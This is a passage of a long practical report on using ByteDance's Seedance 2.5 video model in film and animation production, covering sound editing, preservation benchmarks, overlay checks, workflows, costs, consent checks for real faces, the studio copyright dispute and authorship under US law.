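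### Editing the sound

A table in ByteDance's paper on Seedance 2.0 lists editing a video's audio as unsupported by all four models compared, including Seedance 2.0. According to BytePlus, version 2.5 lets users edit dialogue, language, voices, background music and sound effects separately. Runware adds that users can replace the music with an uploaded recording and use a prompt to limit a dialogue change to a range of seconds.

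To remove music from the rooftop scene, the prompt could be:

> Edit @Video 1. Remove only the background music. Keep the dialogue, lip movements, footsteps, wind and traffic. Keep the picture, camera movement and cuts unchanged.

Removing music from a soundtrack is difficult for much the same reason as keying a wisp of hair. At each instant, each channel holds a single value, the sum of the speech, the music and everything else. Many combinations would give the same sum, so the model has to estimate which part is music. It may leave a trace of the music, remove the wind as well or make the voices sound thin. Leftover music and missing wind are easiest to notice in the pauses between lines, when no speech covers the remaining sound.

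If the production still has the dialogue and music on separate tracks, muting the music track removes the music without affecting the dialogue. Seedance is more useful when the only copy is already mixed, as with a generated clip that came with unwanted music. Removing music doesn't require changing the picture, so the editor can combine the new sound with the original picture after checking that they are in sync. Likewise, it is usually best to keep the original sound after an edit that changes only the picture.

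A change of language does require a new picture if the speaker's mouth is visible. Ines's line, "You're too late", contains no sound that closes the lips. The German "Du kommst zu spät" contains an "m" and a "p", so her lips have to close twice. It also has four syllables where the English has three. BytePlus's example keeps the content of the dialogue and the speaking times, but it also tells Seedance to keep the visuals, which contradicts good lip sync if the model takes it literally. A clearer prompt would be:

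> Edit @Video 1. Change only Ines's line to German: {Du kommst zu spät.} Keep her voice, her quiet delivery and the times when she starts and stops speaking. Change her mouth only as much as the new words require. Keep Daniel's voice, all other sounds and the rest of the picture unchanged.

A literal translation is often too long for the time available. Shortening it before editing is better than making the actor speak unnaturally fast.

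You can change a voice by naming the speaker, attaching a recording of the new voice, and stating that only the sound of the voice comes from the recording. It helps to check afterwards that no other voice has changed and that the stress still falls on the same words. If there are several speakers, it is probably safer to change one at a time, because Seedance 2.0 makes lip-sync errors in such scenes. There is little evidence of how reliable these edits are. ByteDance's benchmark for 2.0 includes sound among its editing tasks, but neither the paper nor the other editing benchmarks described below give a separate score for it.

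### How well models preserve the rest of a clip

The most direct way to measure how well an edit preserves the rest of a clip is to compare pixels outside the edited area. This works when the edit is limited to one object, such as a new violin case, but relighting should change nearly every pixel, and a new camera path moves them all. Several recent benchmarks therefore use a vision-language model to judge what has changed.

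Cong and colleagues' benchmark has 125 cases. Each has a source video, a reference video and something to copy from the reference, such as an object, a lighting style or an effect like rain. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash compares frames from the videos and labels each feature of the source as preserved, altered, missing or replaced by something from the reference. Fixed rules turn the labels into a score from 0 to 5. An edit that clearly copies two or more unwanted features from the reference scores 0 for preservation.

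| Preservation of the source video | Seedance 2.5 | Seedance 2.0 | MiniMax H3 | OmniXRef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New subject or background | 4.25 | 4.03 | 1.97 | 4.67 |
| New lighting or style | 3.02 | 3.95 | 1.75 | 4.65 |
| New visual effect | 2.84 | 3.74 | 1.90 | 4.52 |

For subjects and backgrounds, Seedance 2.5 also scored 4.81 for copying the right thing from the reference, so replacing an object seems to be one of its more dependable edits. For lighting, style and effects, it preserved the source less well than Seedance 2.0 did. In one example, Seedance 2.5 was supposed to add raindrops to a window, but it changed the window frame and brought in a potted plant from the reference video.

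Such copying lowers a clip's score so much under the rules that an average of 2.84 may reflect a mix of nearly perfect clips and useless ones. The average suggests leaving out the reference video when words are enough to describe the rain or the light, since there is then no plant to copy.

Cong and colleagues trained their model specifically for these tasks, so its lead is unsurprising. The judge saw only a few frames, and each category has about 25 cases on average, so the difference between 4.25 and 4.03 could easily be chance. The drops of about 0.9 for style and effects are harder to explain by chance.

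The models rank differently when they edit from text alone. Cong and colleagues also report results from VEFX-Bench, where a model scores from 1 to 4 for how well it confines its changes to the requested edit. Seedance 2.0 scored 3.09, below xAI's Grok Imagine (3.38) but above Kling o3 Omni (3.04) and OmniXRef (2.62). The results don't include Seedance 2.5.

In ByteDance's own tests, *Seedance 2.0* preserved unedited regions best, scoring 3.75 out of 5, ahead of Kling 3 Omni at 3.09. It scored 2.20 out of 3 for carrying out the requested edit, slightly behind Kling O1 at 2.29. All the models sometimes did not make a requested edit or changed something outside it.

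A model can score well on preservation by ignoring the requested edit, since returning the source clip unchanged would preserve everything. In Cong and colleagues' tests of new subjects and backgrounds, the model RefVFX scored 4.55 for preservation but only 0.94 for copying what the task required.

*Thinking on Shots* (Wu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested Seedance 2.0 on 25 multi-shot videos, each about a minute long, with about five requested changes per video. The researchers cut the videos into short pieces of fixed length and gave Seedance the full list of changes for every piece. It scored 82.25 out of 100 for preserving the source, the highest of four systems, but the researchers attribute this partly to requested changes it didn't make.

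The examples also show what can go wrong when a prompt contains instructions for other shots. One instruction was to turn the human figures on two computer screens into green aliens, but Seedance 2.0 also turned an unrelated person in another shot into one. A skeleton that should have worn a red Christmas hat lost it in a later shot.

Wu, Long and colleagues built software that finds the cuts, edits only the shots where the object appears and supplies the same before-and-after picture each time. HappyHorse, another video model, made the edits. The software raised HappyHorse's average score from 69.61 to 81.84, compared with 79.47 for Seedance 2.0. In 45 rankings by nine experts, the software's videos came first about 76 per cent of the time.

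Seedance users can do much the same by hand by splitting the sequence at its cuts, sending only the shots that need a change, and giving each shot only the instructions that apply to it. They can use the same reference image of the changed object every time. If an edit fails, trying again from the original rather than the failed version keeps unwanted changes from building up.

### An overlay test

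An ordinary editing program can show where an edited clip differs from its source:

1. Put the source on one track and the edited clip above it, at the same size and frame rate.
2. Line them up at a sharp event near the start, such as the violin case touching the roof.
3. Set the upper clip's blending mode to Difference. For each colour in each pixel, the program now shows |A − B|, where A is the value in the source and B the value in the edit. Identical pixels are black.
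4. Brighten the result about eight times. A change from 120 to 126 on a scale of 0 to 255 gives only 6, which looks black until the brightening raises it to 48.
5. Make a comparison for compression. Export the source at the edited clip's resolution and in the same format, then compare that copy with the source in the same way. The faint pattern that remains comes from the export, so only brighter areas in the real test need attention.
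6. Look at frames near the start, middle and end, then play the whole clip.

| What appears | What it probably means |
|---|---|
| A bright shape only where the edit should be | The edit stayed in its area |
| Double outlines around moving things only | The timing has slipped by a frame or more |
| Double outlines around everything, including walls | The picture has shifted or changed size |
| An even glow across the frame | The overall colour or brightness has changed |
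| A bright patch on a face or hand | Seedance has redrawn part of the performance |

If the new violin case looks right but Ines's face has changed, an artist can draw a soft mask around the case and lay only that part of the edited clip over the original footage, which keeps her original face. The two clips have to line up closely, and this won't work for a new light that falls on everything.

After relighting, the whole frame will glow in Difference mode, so it is more useful to lay one clip over the other at half opacity, which still shows whether eyes, mouths and hands are in the same places. An overlay won't work if the camera path has changed. In that case, you can play the clips side by side to count the people and objects and check that each action happens at the same time.

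You can compare the two soundtracks by lining them up, inverting the polarity of one and playing them together. Identical sounds cancel out, leaving only the differences. If Seedance has regenerated the whole soundtrack, hardly anything will cancel, even where the two versions sound alike. You can then compare them line by line through headphones instead.

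## Fitting the controls into an animation or film production

An edited shot that comes back seven frames too long is a nuisance because other shots follow it and other people still have to work on it. In a conventional production, animators, compositors and sound mixers pass on files that the next person can take apart and change. Seedance 2.5 can do some of the work of all three, but it returns a finished video, so it suits shots that need little further work better than shots that several people still have to adjust.

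### An animated short

Suppose a small studio is making a two-minute animated film in 24 five-second shots. In a conventional 3D production, artists model the characters and sets, then rig the characters (give them a digital skeleton with controls). They then animate them, design the surfaces and lights, and render the frames. Seedance could replace much of the work between the rough staging and the final frames.

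| Stage | What Seedance can do | What the studio passes on | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storyboard | Turn drawn panels into rough moving shots | The panels, as images | Nothing, if it keeps the drawings |
| Character and set design | Work from pictures in place of finished 3D models | Pictures of each character from several sides | A model that looks the same in every shot |
| Staging and camera | Follow a coarse white model | A grey clip at 24 frames per second | Very little, if it keeps the 3D scene |
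| Animation | Generate the performance from a prompt or a motion reference | One video per shot | Keyframes that an animator can adjust |
| Surfaces, light and rendering | Take the look from images | The same video | Separate layers for light, shadow and depth |
| Corrections | Edit the picture or sound | A new version of the whole shot | Certainty that the approved parts stay the same |
| Sound | Generate speech, effects and music with the picture | A mixed soundtrack | A separate track for each sound |

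The controls fit best during staging, because the studio would build a rough 3D scene anyway. If the director later wants a lower camera, an artist can change the scene and render a new white model. The next generated clip will follow the new camera, but it will also contain a new performance.

A studio that uses a video model gives up the most control in animation. In Maya, a widely used 3D animation program, an animator who wants a hand to arrive three frames later moves a few keyframes and leaves everything else alone. Zhu and colleagues make the same point about rendering in Blender, where moving the camera doesn't alter the objects and changing a material doesn't alter their motion. Video models don't guarantee that changing one thing will leave the rest unchanged.

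With Seedance, the studio has to direct a character's performance largely in words. To show a change of emotion, *How To Use Seedance 2.5* recommends describing two to four visible or audible signs, such as a shift in gaze or a change in breathing. If the reaction still comes too early, the studio can generate the shot again, edit it or change its speed in an editing program.

Runway, a video-generation company that offers Seedance 2.5 on its platform, lets users make corrections by drawing on a frame of the source video. The drawing becomes an image reference for that moment. This suits the many directors who already give notes by circling what they want changed.

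Changes that affect many shots are much harder. For *CraftTrace*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) interviewed six filmmakers who had used generative tools. The filmmakers had to find the affected shots one by one, write similar prompts repeatedly, and check the results for consistency by hand. One said that finished footage hides many of the decisions behind it. Another had to go back to the script and character designs to understand how a shot came about.

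The studio can make this easier by saving the prompt, references, white model, settings and model version for every accepted shot. These files won't reproduce the shot exactly, but they show the next artist what the studio asked for.

*Seedance 2.5来了，但行业真的准备好了吗？* (市象, 2026) reports a similar attempt on a larger scale. A company in Hangzhou set out to make an animated feature in 4K, using AI for part of the modelling, rigging and rendering. After half a year, it had about 20 minutes of finished film. Cao Yun, an employee, said the models could produce a good-looking shot but could not reliably match it to the dozens of shots around it. The team filled the gaps with hand-built 3D models and repairs, and the company lowered its target from 4K to 1080p.

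Most of that half-year came before the launch of Seedance 2.5, so the project is mainly evidence about earlier models. A 24-shot film also has far fewer opportunities for mismatches than a feature-length film. Still, the studio would be wise to make three or four consecutive shots before it commits to the other 20.

### A live-action effects shot

The rooftop scene with Ines and Daniel needs a different plan, because the actors' performances come from a camera. Seedance could help at several stages:

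1. **Planning.** The white model serves as previs. Seedance can turn it into a more finished picture, which helps the director and the cinematographer agree on the light before they book a studio. The crew will not use this clip in the film, so small errors do no harm.
2. **Filming.** Seedance saves little here. The crew still needs actors, a green screen and a solid piece of parapet. It should also record the lens, the camera's height and its distance from the actors, because an artist will need them later.
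3. **Editing.** Seedance can put a temporary roof and city behind the actors, so that the editor and director don't have to judge the scene against green. A 720p clip is good enough for this. Small changes to a face matter less than usual, because the original footage replaces the temporary version later.
4. **Making the background.** An artist works out the camera's path from the footage, a process called matchmoving, and copies it into a 3D scene of the empty roof. The scene becomes a white model, and Seedance generates the roof and the city. The resulting clip contains no depth information or geometry, and its edges may not line up exactly with the 3D scene.
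5. **Compositing.** The compositor lays the keyed actors over the generated roof, then adds their shadows and matches the colours. Seedance supplies no matte, so this step depends on ordinary keying.

If the camera moves only a little, the artist can avoid some of the alignment problems in the fourth step. They can take one good frame from the generated clip, correct it in a painting program and project it onto the simple shapes in the 3D scene, like a slide onto a wall. The 3D program then moves the camera, so the bricks stay in place and the artist can render the shot again with the same result. The city won't have moving traffic unless someone adds it, and large camera moves will reveal surfaces that the frame didn't show.

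For a wide shot where the actors appear small, the team could skip the last two steps and use a green-screen edit as the final picture, as long as they expect few later corrections.

### The plug-ins and Seedance Studio

An artist who builds a white model normally has to render it, upload it and download the result. The Chinese outlet AIX财经, in a review carried by 钛媒体, reports that plug-ins for Maya and Blender let artists use Seedance's white-model and green-screen features inside those programs. Neither ByteDance Seed's launch post nor BytePlus's guide mentions the plug-ins. AIX财经 ran its tests in Jimeng, so its results don't show how well the plug-ins work.

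A plug-in could save time by exporting the clip with the right length and frame rate and without path lines or animation controls. The studio would still lose editable motion at the animation stage unless the plug-in returned it, and AIX财经 doesn't report that it does. Before installing one, a studio should find out whether it uploads a rendered clip or the whole 3D scene, since a car company's scene, for example, may contain an unreleased design.

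In August, ByteDance was also testing Seedance Studio, a platform that 市象 describes as covering the work from the first idea through generation and revision to the finished video. By contrast, Jimeng and Doubao mainly produce individual clips. If Seedance Studio records which characters and references belong to which shots, it could solve part of the problem described by the filmmakers in Li and colleagues' study. 市象 doesn't report whether the platform can export projects to ordinary editing software.

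### Resolution, colour and file formats

Descriptions of Seedance 2.5's resolution disagree partly because the options have changed. In June, BestHub's *ByteDance Unveils Seedance 2.5* reported that the new model had native 4K. In August, Kittl gave the maximum as 1080p, citing BytePlus's model list, and noted that the older Seedance 2.0 could produce 4K. The separate 4K version of 2.5 did not come out until October.

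The available resolutions also depend on the service. Runway offers 480p, 720p and 1080p, while the Cloudflare preview lists only 480p and 720p. Wiro's *Seedance 2.5 Reference-to-Video* (2026) lists prices for 1080p but limits the output setting to 480p or 720p. A production team should generate a short clip on its chosen service and check the file's resolution before promising one.

Seedance 2.5 outputs 10-bit colour at 24 frames per second, according to Kittl, which cites BytePlus. Ten bits allow 1,024 levels each of red, green and blue, compared with 256 in the 8-bit video common on the web. The extra levels make visible bands less likely when a colourist brightens a night sky. Wiro recommends MOV files over MP4 for colour grading, keying and compositing. But MOV is only a container, and neither Wiro nor Cloudflare says which compression the files use. A free program such as MediaInfo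 can show a file's compression and actual colour depth.

The specification from Digital Cinema Initiatives (DCI), a body set up by the major Hollywood studios, gives an idea of what a cinema needs:

| | Seedance 2.5 at 1080p | DCI cinema file |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | 1920 × 1080 pixels | Up to 2048 × 1080 (2K) or 4096 × 2160 (4K) |
| Frame rate | 24 per second | 24 per second as standard |
| Colour depth | 10 bits per colour | 12 bits per colour |
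| Format | MP4 or MOV | JPEG 2000, which compresses each frame separately |
| Sound | A soundtrack inside the video file | Uncompressed, with separate channels |

Mastering software can convert one into the other. To fill the common 2K widescreen format, 1998 pixels wide, it would enlarge the picture by about 4 per cent, and few viewers would notice. Converting 10-bit colour to 12-bit makes the file valid but doesn't add finer shades. The sound needs more work, since cinemas usually play at least six channels and the mixer may have only a finished soundtrack to divide among them.

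1080p output is technically sufficient for a 2K cinema release. But the specification doesn't cover errors such as a collar that changes shape, which are hard to see on a phone but visible on a large screen.

Upscaling, which Runway offers as a separate step, can increase the number of pixels after generation. An upscaler adds plausible detail, so an artist should compare faces and lettering before and after. A 4K label doesn't show whether the detail came from the video model or an upscaler.

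Effects work also needs files that keep detail in very bright areas. Cameras used for films can record this detail, so a colourist can darken a floodlight and still see its shape. BytePlus's guide mentions no output format designed to preserve it. One way to test a generated clip is to darken it heavily in a grading program. If a floodlight turns into a flat grey patch, the file has no further detail there, and the clip may not match the camera footage around it.

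### The price of an attempt

BytePlus charges by the token, a unit based on the number of pixels the model processes. Wiro gives the formula:

tokens = width × height × (input seconds + output seconds) × 24 / 1024

The input seconds are the combined length of all reference videos. Images and audio recordings don't add to the cost. A 10-second clip at 720p, guided by a 10-second white model, uses 1280 × 720 × 20 × 24 / 1024 = 432,000 tokens. At Wiro's rate of $0.0064 per thousand tokens, the clip costs about $2.76.

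According to CometAPI, BytePlus itself charges $6.40 per million tokens for requests with video input, the same as Wiro, and $10.70 for requests without it. Without a white model, the same clip would use half as many tokens at the higher rate and cost $2.31. The white model adds about 45 cents, so it pays for itself if it prevents one failed attempt in every five or six.

Segmind's *Seedance 2.5 Pricing* explains that BytePlus also sets a minimum charge for reference videos, billing them as at least two-thirds of the output's length, rounded up to a whole second. A 5-second clip is therefore billed for at least 4 seconds of input. At 720p, the formula gives $1.244 for that clip with the minimum input and $4.838 with the maximum of 30 seconds. CometAPI reports the same two figures as BytePlus's published range, which is good evidence that the resellers have the formula right.

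Zhu and colleagues paid 52,353 yuan for 6,440 short clips, or about 8.1 yuan each. That is about $1.13 at the exchange rate in TechNode's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 video model costs about $0.14 per second* (2026), which converted 46 yuan to $6.40 in March. BytePlus charges $1.16 for a 5-second clip at 720p without video input, so the two prices agree well if most of the clips lasted 5 seconds.

### The price of an accepted shot

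A production pays for the clips it rejects as well as those it uses. BytePlus doesn't charge when generation fails, but it does charge for a completed clip with a visible error, such as a hand with six fingers. If each attempt costs c and has a probability p of being acceptable, an accepted shot costs c/p on average.

The table below assumes that one attempt in four is acceptable. This rate is slightly higher than in Zhu and colleagues' tests, where Seedance met every requirement in 20.7 per cent of reference tasks.

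| 10-second shot with a 10-second white model | Cost per attempt | Cost per accepted shot |
|---|---|---|
| 480p | $1.23 | $4.92 |
| 720p | $2.76 | $11.06 |
| 1080p | $6.80 | $27.22 |

For the 24-shot animated film, each 5-second attempt with a white model costs $1.38 at 720p. If one attempt in four is acceptable, the average accepted shot costs $5.53 and the whole film about $133. About 10 per cent of shots would still have no acceptable version after eight attempts. A difficult shot that works only once in 50 attempts costs $69, as much as a dozen ordinary shots, so it is usually better to simplify such a shot than to keep paying for more attempts.

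Labor costs more than tokens in this example. If an artist earning $40 an hour spends 10 minutes per attempt adjusting the prompt and checking the result, each attempt costs another $6.67, and the average cost of an accepted shot rises from $5.53 to about $32. The whole film then costs about $773, more than four-fifths of it wages. Waiting for clips to generate may add to this. Kittl found that even a short clip took minutes, and gave speed its lowest score, 3 out of 5.

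Segmind and CometAPI both recommend drafting at 480p and switching to a higher resolution once the shot works. In Cao Yun's experience with both Seedance 2.0 and 2.5, however, the same prompt could produce a noticeably different clip at a higher resolution, with new problems. Drafting at 480p may therefore save less than expected.

Based on the figures in the table, finding a good draft costs an average of $4.92. If its staging always carried over to 1080p, the final version would need one attempt and the total would be $11.72, compared with $27.22 for working at 1080p from the start. If nothing carried over, the total would be $32.14. Drafting breaks even if about 31 per cent of attempts at the final version succeed, so a good draft has to raise the success rate only slightly from 25 per cent to pay for itself. A production can roughly estimate its own success rate from its first ten or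 so shots.

Actual success rates vary widely. 市象 reports that the first 22 minutes of *Hell Grind*, a feature made with AI, required more than 16,000 video clips for 253 finished shots. That is about 63 clips per shot, or a success rate of 1.6 per cent. If each clip had cost $1.16, the video alone would have cost about $18,500, or $840 per finished minute. 市象 doesn't name the model or the length of the clips, so this is only an estimate of what such a low success rate would cost with Seedance 2.5.

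A contractor in Zhengzhou that makes animated dramas for phones has much less to spend, earning about 500 yuan (roughly $70) per finished minute. A minute of 720p video without a white model costs $13.87, so the fee would cover about five attempts at every second, with nothing left to pay staff. The contractor uses Seedance 2.5 for characters' first appearances, large scenes and the sample it makes to win the job. It uses Seedance 2.0 or something cheaper for the rest. According to the reseller APIYI (2026), Seedance 2.5 costs about 1.5 times as much per token as 2.0.

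### What practitioners found

In AIX财经's tests, which 钛媒体 published two days after the launch, Seedance produced a usable result within one or two attempts for most scenes. The reviewer uploaded a white model of a city, built from plain blocks, and asked for the ruins of a futuristic city. The buildings kept their positions, and the reviewer saw no obvious errors in perspective. Another test replaced a pen with a phone and left the rest of the clip unchanged. 市象 reports that some people from traditional film-making see Seedance's control of light and space as a great advance.

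*ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 generates 30-second video clips with built-in audio* (Kobsik, 2026) reports that ByteDance made a demonstration film, *The Missing Pair*, entirely with Seedance 2.5. The film shows that the model can supply all the pictures for a short film. It is of little help in estimating another studio's costs without the number of rejected clips and the hours of work.

The sceptics' best evidence comes from longer projects. Both accounts can be right, because Cao Yun's team works on shots that have to match the ones around them, whereas AIX财经's reviewer mostly judged clips alone. Even that reviewer found problems when clips had to fit together. When the reviewer extended a sword fight by 10 seconds, the characters looked the same, but they stood still for too long and then began what seemed like a separate fight. A drinks advertisement made with 30 reference images showed people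 picking lemons but ended with orange juice.

Cao Yun's colleagues eventually went back to Seedance 2.0. It filled in details when a prompt was vague, while 2.5 followed instructions more strictly and gave worse results if the user couldn't describe the camera, the light and the character's state. The colleagues also knew what to expect from 2.0.

Kittl gave 2.5 a 4.5 out of 5 for following prompts, but found that it merged the shots in explicit shot lists and ignored the requested number of scenes, which 2.0 handled more literally. This is consistent with the findings above if 2.5 is stricter about what appears in a shot and looser about where the cuts fall. Generating each shot separately avoids the problem, and a white model can also show the cuts. Kittl sells access to both versions. It tested vertical clips, mostly 6 to 12 seconds long, so its scores may not apply to a film.

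A team of three made the first six episodes of the Chinese series *The Laid-Off Girl* (被裁掉的女孩) with LibTV, and the first season passed 300 million plays on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The team switched to Seedance 2.5 for the second season, which viewers liked less. This is poor evidence against the model, because viewers complained about a weaker plot as well as more artificial-looking characters, and the team had less time for the script because it was releasing episodes faster.

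The other series, *Guixu* (归墟), is the work of one person, known as 泫九. It was his first AI drama, but he had more than ten years of experience in game art, online-shop design and advertising. He thinks the model determines whether someone can make a picture, but making it worth watching is up to the creator.

Public accounts of Seedance 2.5 being used for live-action effects are much harder to find than accounts of its use in short dramas and animation, so effects supervisors have to rely mostly on their own tests for now.

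### Changes to people's jobs

The white-model workflow moves work from the end of a production to the beginning. A studio may need fewer people to design surfaces and render frames, but it still needs someone who can stage a scene in 3D and choose a lens. Someone also has to compare each new clip with the clips before and after it, which takes longer as the number of attempts grows.

At the Hangzhou company, people without a director's training had to learn how to specify cameras and lighting. The company also limited each employee's computing and marked down those who exceeded the limit or produced no usable footage. This may control costs in the short term, but it discourages people from learning a new model, because learning involves making bad clips. According to 市象, this pressure was one reason the team returned to 2.0.

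The contractor in Zhengzhou laid off nearly ten people in one week while still hiring others. Its clients were paying less per minute but expected quality that used to cost twice as much. Both cases come from a very competitive part of the Chinese industry, and neither shows what will happen to an effects studio with long contracts and specialised staff.

### Other tools a studio could choose

MiniMax H3 is the closest rival with published measurements for this kind of control. It scored about as well as Seedance 2.5 in Qiu and colleagues' tests with 3D renders, and the two were also close in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark:

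| Original prompts, all types of input | Requirements met | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 68.5% | 26.9% |
| MiniMax H3 | 66.5% | 28.2% |
| Wan | 46.8% | 8.4% |

A prompt-rewriting method called TIDE raised the share of fully completed tasks to 31.1 per cent for Seedance and 33.2 per cent for H3. Both gains are larger than the difference between the models, so a studio may benefit more from improving its prompts than from switching between the two.

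Zhu and colleagues ran H3 and Wan on their own machines, which they could not do with Seedance. A studio that does the same can keep unreleased footage in-house and use one unchanged version of the model until the film is finished. With the same seed, software and hardware, it can usually repeat a result very closely. But it has to buy or rent the machines and employ someone to maintain them. The provider of a hosted model may change or withdraw it during a long production. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its video model Sora in the period that *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* covers.

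Some other hosted models are cheaper than Seedance 2.5. In late August, CometAPI charged $0.231 per second for Seedance 2.5 at 720p, $0.123 for Vidu Q3 and $0.10 for Wan 3.0. Seedance would need a success rate about 2.3 times that of Wan 3.0 to cost the same per accepted clip. The Wan results in the table don't show whether it does, because Zhu and colleagues ran a version of Wan on their own machines instead of using CometAPI's service.

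Kling is a reasonable alternative for shots with several references. In the tests described earlier, it came close to Seedance 2.0 at keeping references apart, and one version was slightly better at carrying out requested edits. But those tests covered the Kling 3.0 generation and O1, and Wiro now lists a fourth-generation model. An editing team might also consider Runway's Aleph 2.0, since Runway designed the Aleph models to change existing footage. There seem to be no public comparisons with Seedance 2.5 on the same clips, but Runway also offers Seedance, so its customers can try the same edit on an approved take with both models.

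Conventional rendering remains the better choice when a production expects late changes. Suppose the director of the animated short changes the main character's coat from red to green, and the coat appears in all 24 shots. In a 3D production, an artist changes one material and renders the 2,880 frames again, and the character's movements stay exactly the same. If each frame takes 10 minutes, 20 computers can finish in a day.

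With Seedance, the studio would have to edit 24 clips. If one result in four is acceptable, the work would take about 96 attempts and cost about $133, which may well be cheaper than the rendering. But at 10 minutes per attempt, an artist would spend 16 hours on them, and the green could still differ from shot to shot. A sensible compromise is to render the recurring characters conventionally and use Seedance for shots that stand alone, such as a dream sequence or a view of the city that appears only once.

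## What the service refuses, and who owns the result

ByteDance screens uploads for real people, so even a shot that suits Seedance can fail before generation starts. The screening affects any green-screen take and most of the rooftop prompts, which use the actors' portraits or voices. In practice, a production can use this material only if it can show ByteDance that its performers agreed.

### Real faces and voices

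The restrictions began with Seedance 2.0. In February 2026, ByteDance suspended a feature that could imitate a person's voice from a photograph of their face (TechNode, 2026). Jimeng stopped accepting realistic photos and videos of people as references, and both Jimeng and Doubao added a check in which users record their own face and voice. According to Sixth Tone, Jimeng blocked celebrity faces and made users verify their identity before generating videos of themselves. CapCut also blocked pictures of real faces, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*.

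These checks suit someone who wants to appear in their own clip. A production with a cast can upload other people through ByteDance's developer services. Developments Today reports that BytePlus barred realistic faces as source material for Seedance 2.0, but let business customers use a library of more than 10,000 virtual people, or real people's faces with their explicit permission.

The reseller APIYI applies the same face rules to Seedance 2.5. Its process for a real performer has four steps:

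1. The production creates a verification link and sends it to the actor.
2. The actor opens it on a phone, logs in to a Volcano Engine account and completes a liveness check. This confirms that a live person is in front of the camera, rather than a photograph.
3. The production receives a group of files reserved for that actor and uploads pictures, video or audio to it. The service checks that the face matches.
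4. Each accepted file gets an ID, which the production uses in its requests.

APIYI adds that an actor who changes costume doesn't have to verify again. BytePlus has a similar process for customers outside China, in which the production invites the actor to confirm their consent and identity.

It's unclear how the process handles a take that shows two people. Each group belongs to one actor, so the face check might reject a clip that contains both Ines and Daniel. A production should test this with a phone recording before booking a studio. If the check rejects the clip, the crew could film the actors separately, although Daniel would then have no real sleeve to take hold of.

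Outside platforms handle consent differently, so a face accepted on one may be refused on another. ComfyUI, a program for building image and video workflows, requires verification for real people in Seedance 2.0 but not for AI-generated portraits. At least one other reseller of 2.0 detects faces and asks the user to declare that they have consent. Runway's guide to 2.5 doesn't mention real faces, so the platform may still refuse them.

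If the characters don't have to look like particular actors, AI-generated portraits and a coarse white model avoid the problem. They are much less useful when the director wants to keep a real performance.

### How often Seedance refused requests

Zhu and colleagues' tests give the best available count of refusals. To measure how well Seedance 2.5 handled single requirements, Zhu and colleagues submitted 1,507 requests and received 1,235 videos, so 18 per cent of the requests produced nothing. The losses were concentrated in requests with references. MiniMax H3, which the researchers ran on their own machines, provides a comparison:

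| Input | VComBench tasks fully judged, Seedance 2.5 | Single-requirement trials scored, Seedance 2.5 | Single-requirement trials scored, H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 124 of 128 (97%) | 526 | 544 |
| First frame | 99 of 113 (88%) | 402 | 444 |
| References | 82 of 139 (59%) | 273 | 470 |

With references, Seedance had only 58 per cent as many scored trials as H3, compared with 97 per cent with text alone. These ratios are close to those in the benchmark, so a few unusual tasks are unlikely to have caused the pattern.

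The pictures seem to have affected refusals more than the wording did. Zhu and colleagues also ran the reference tasks with rewritten prompts, and the number they could judge barely changed, from 82 to 81 or 83. They weren't trying to get past the filter, though, so prompts rewritten for that purpose might have been refused less often.

A production's refusal rate for reference requests could differ greatly from 41 per cent. It could be far lower if the actors are verified, but ByteDance could reject nearly all the portraits if they are unverified. Zhu and colleagues attribute the missing videos to content moderation, but they don't say how many were blocked for each reason, such as real faces, famous characters or violence. A few clips may also be missing because the automatic judge failed. The tasks came from public benchmarks, whose pictures differ from a studio's own designs.

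Generating a clip again may fix an error such as a sixth finger, but a refused portrait will probably fail the same check again. It makes sense to test every important reference in a short, cheap request before spending money on shots built around it.

### The dispute with the film studios

On 11 February 2026, the film-maker Ruairi Robinson posted a realistic video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt, made with Seedance 2.0 and a two-line prompt. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, accused ByteDance of using American copyrighted works without permission "on a massive scale". The actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected to the use of its members' faces and voices, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily.

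Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance and Netflix each sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter. The Motion Picture Association also sent one on 20 February, its first to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). The complaints covered the model's output and its training. Disney called the use of its characters a "virtual smash-and-grab", and Warner Bros. argued that ByteDance had trained the model on the studio's material, as ArcaMax reported.

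ByteDance replied that it respected intellectual property and would strengthen its safeguards. US senators Marsha Blackburn and Peter Welch called these promises a "delay tactic" and told the company to shut the model down, according to Blackburn's office.

The MPA instead signed a memorandum of understanding with ByteDance on 17 August on safeguards for the company's video and image models. The memorandum covers models offered through services including TikTok, CapCut and Dreamina. Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026) reproduces the announcement, which credits Seedance 2.5 with further progress in protecting intellectual property.

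The companies didn't share specific details of the agreement, according to TheWrap. The announcement mentions no licence for the studios' films, no payment and no settlement of claims over training. The agreement reduces the risk that the MPA will try to stop the service, but individual studios may still be free to sue. It also doesn't protect users who generate someone else's character. A clip that passes ByteDance's filter can still infringe copyright, and the filter could also block a studio from uploading a famous character it owns.

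### Who owns the finished clip

A distributor normally asks a producer to prove ownership of a film. An AI service may promise in its terms that the user owns the output, but a contract can't create copyright where the law recognises none.

US copyright law requires a human author. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* that prompts alone don't give users of current systems enough control over the output to count as its authors. A prompt conveys ideas, and the system determines how they're expressed. Generating the shot 50 times and choosing the best version doesn't change this.

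If a person puts their own copyrightable work into an AI system and it remains perceptible in the output, the Office considers them the author of at least that part. The report's example is *Rose Enigma*, which the artist Kris Kashtanova made by giving an AI system a hand-drawn picture. The Office registered what remained visible of the drawing and excluded what the system had added. People can also claim copyright in their own changes to generated material and in a creative arrangement of it, such as the edit of a film.

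The report doesn't rule on white models or green-screen footage. The table below applies its reasoning to them and isn't settled law.

| Method | Human work still perceptible | Likely US position |
|---|---|---|
| Text prompt only | None in the picture | No copyright in the clip itself |
| Coarse white model | Staging, camera movement and cuts | Arguable, if these are creative enough as a whole |
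| Fine white model | The same, plus the modelled shapes | Stronger, especially for an invented character |
| Filmed movement as a motion reference | The movement | Weak for an ordinary action, stronger for original choreography |
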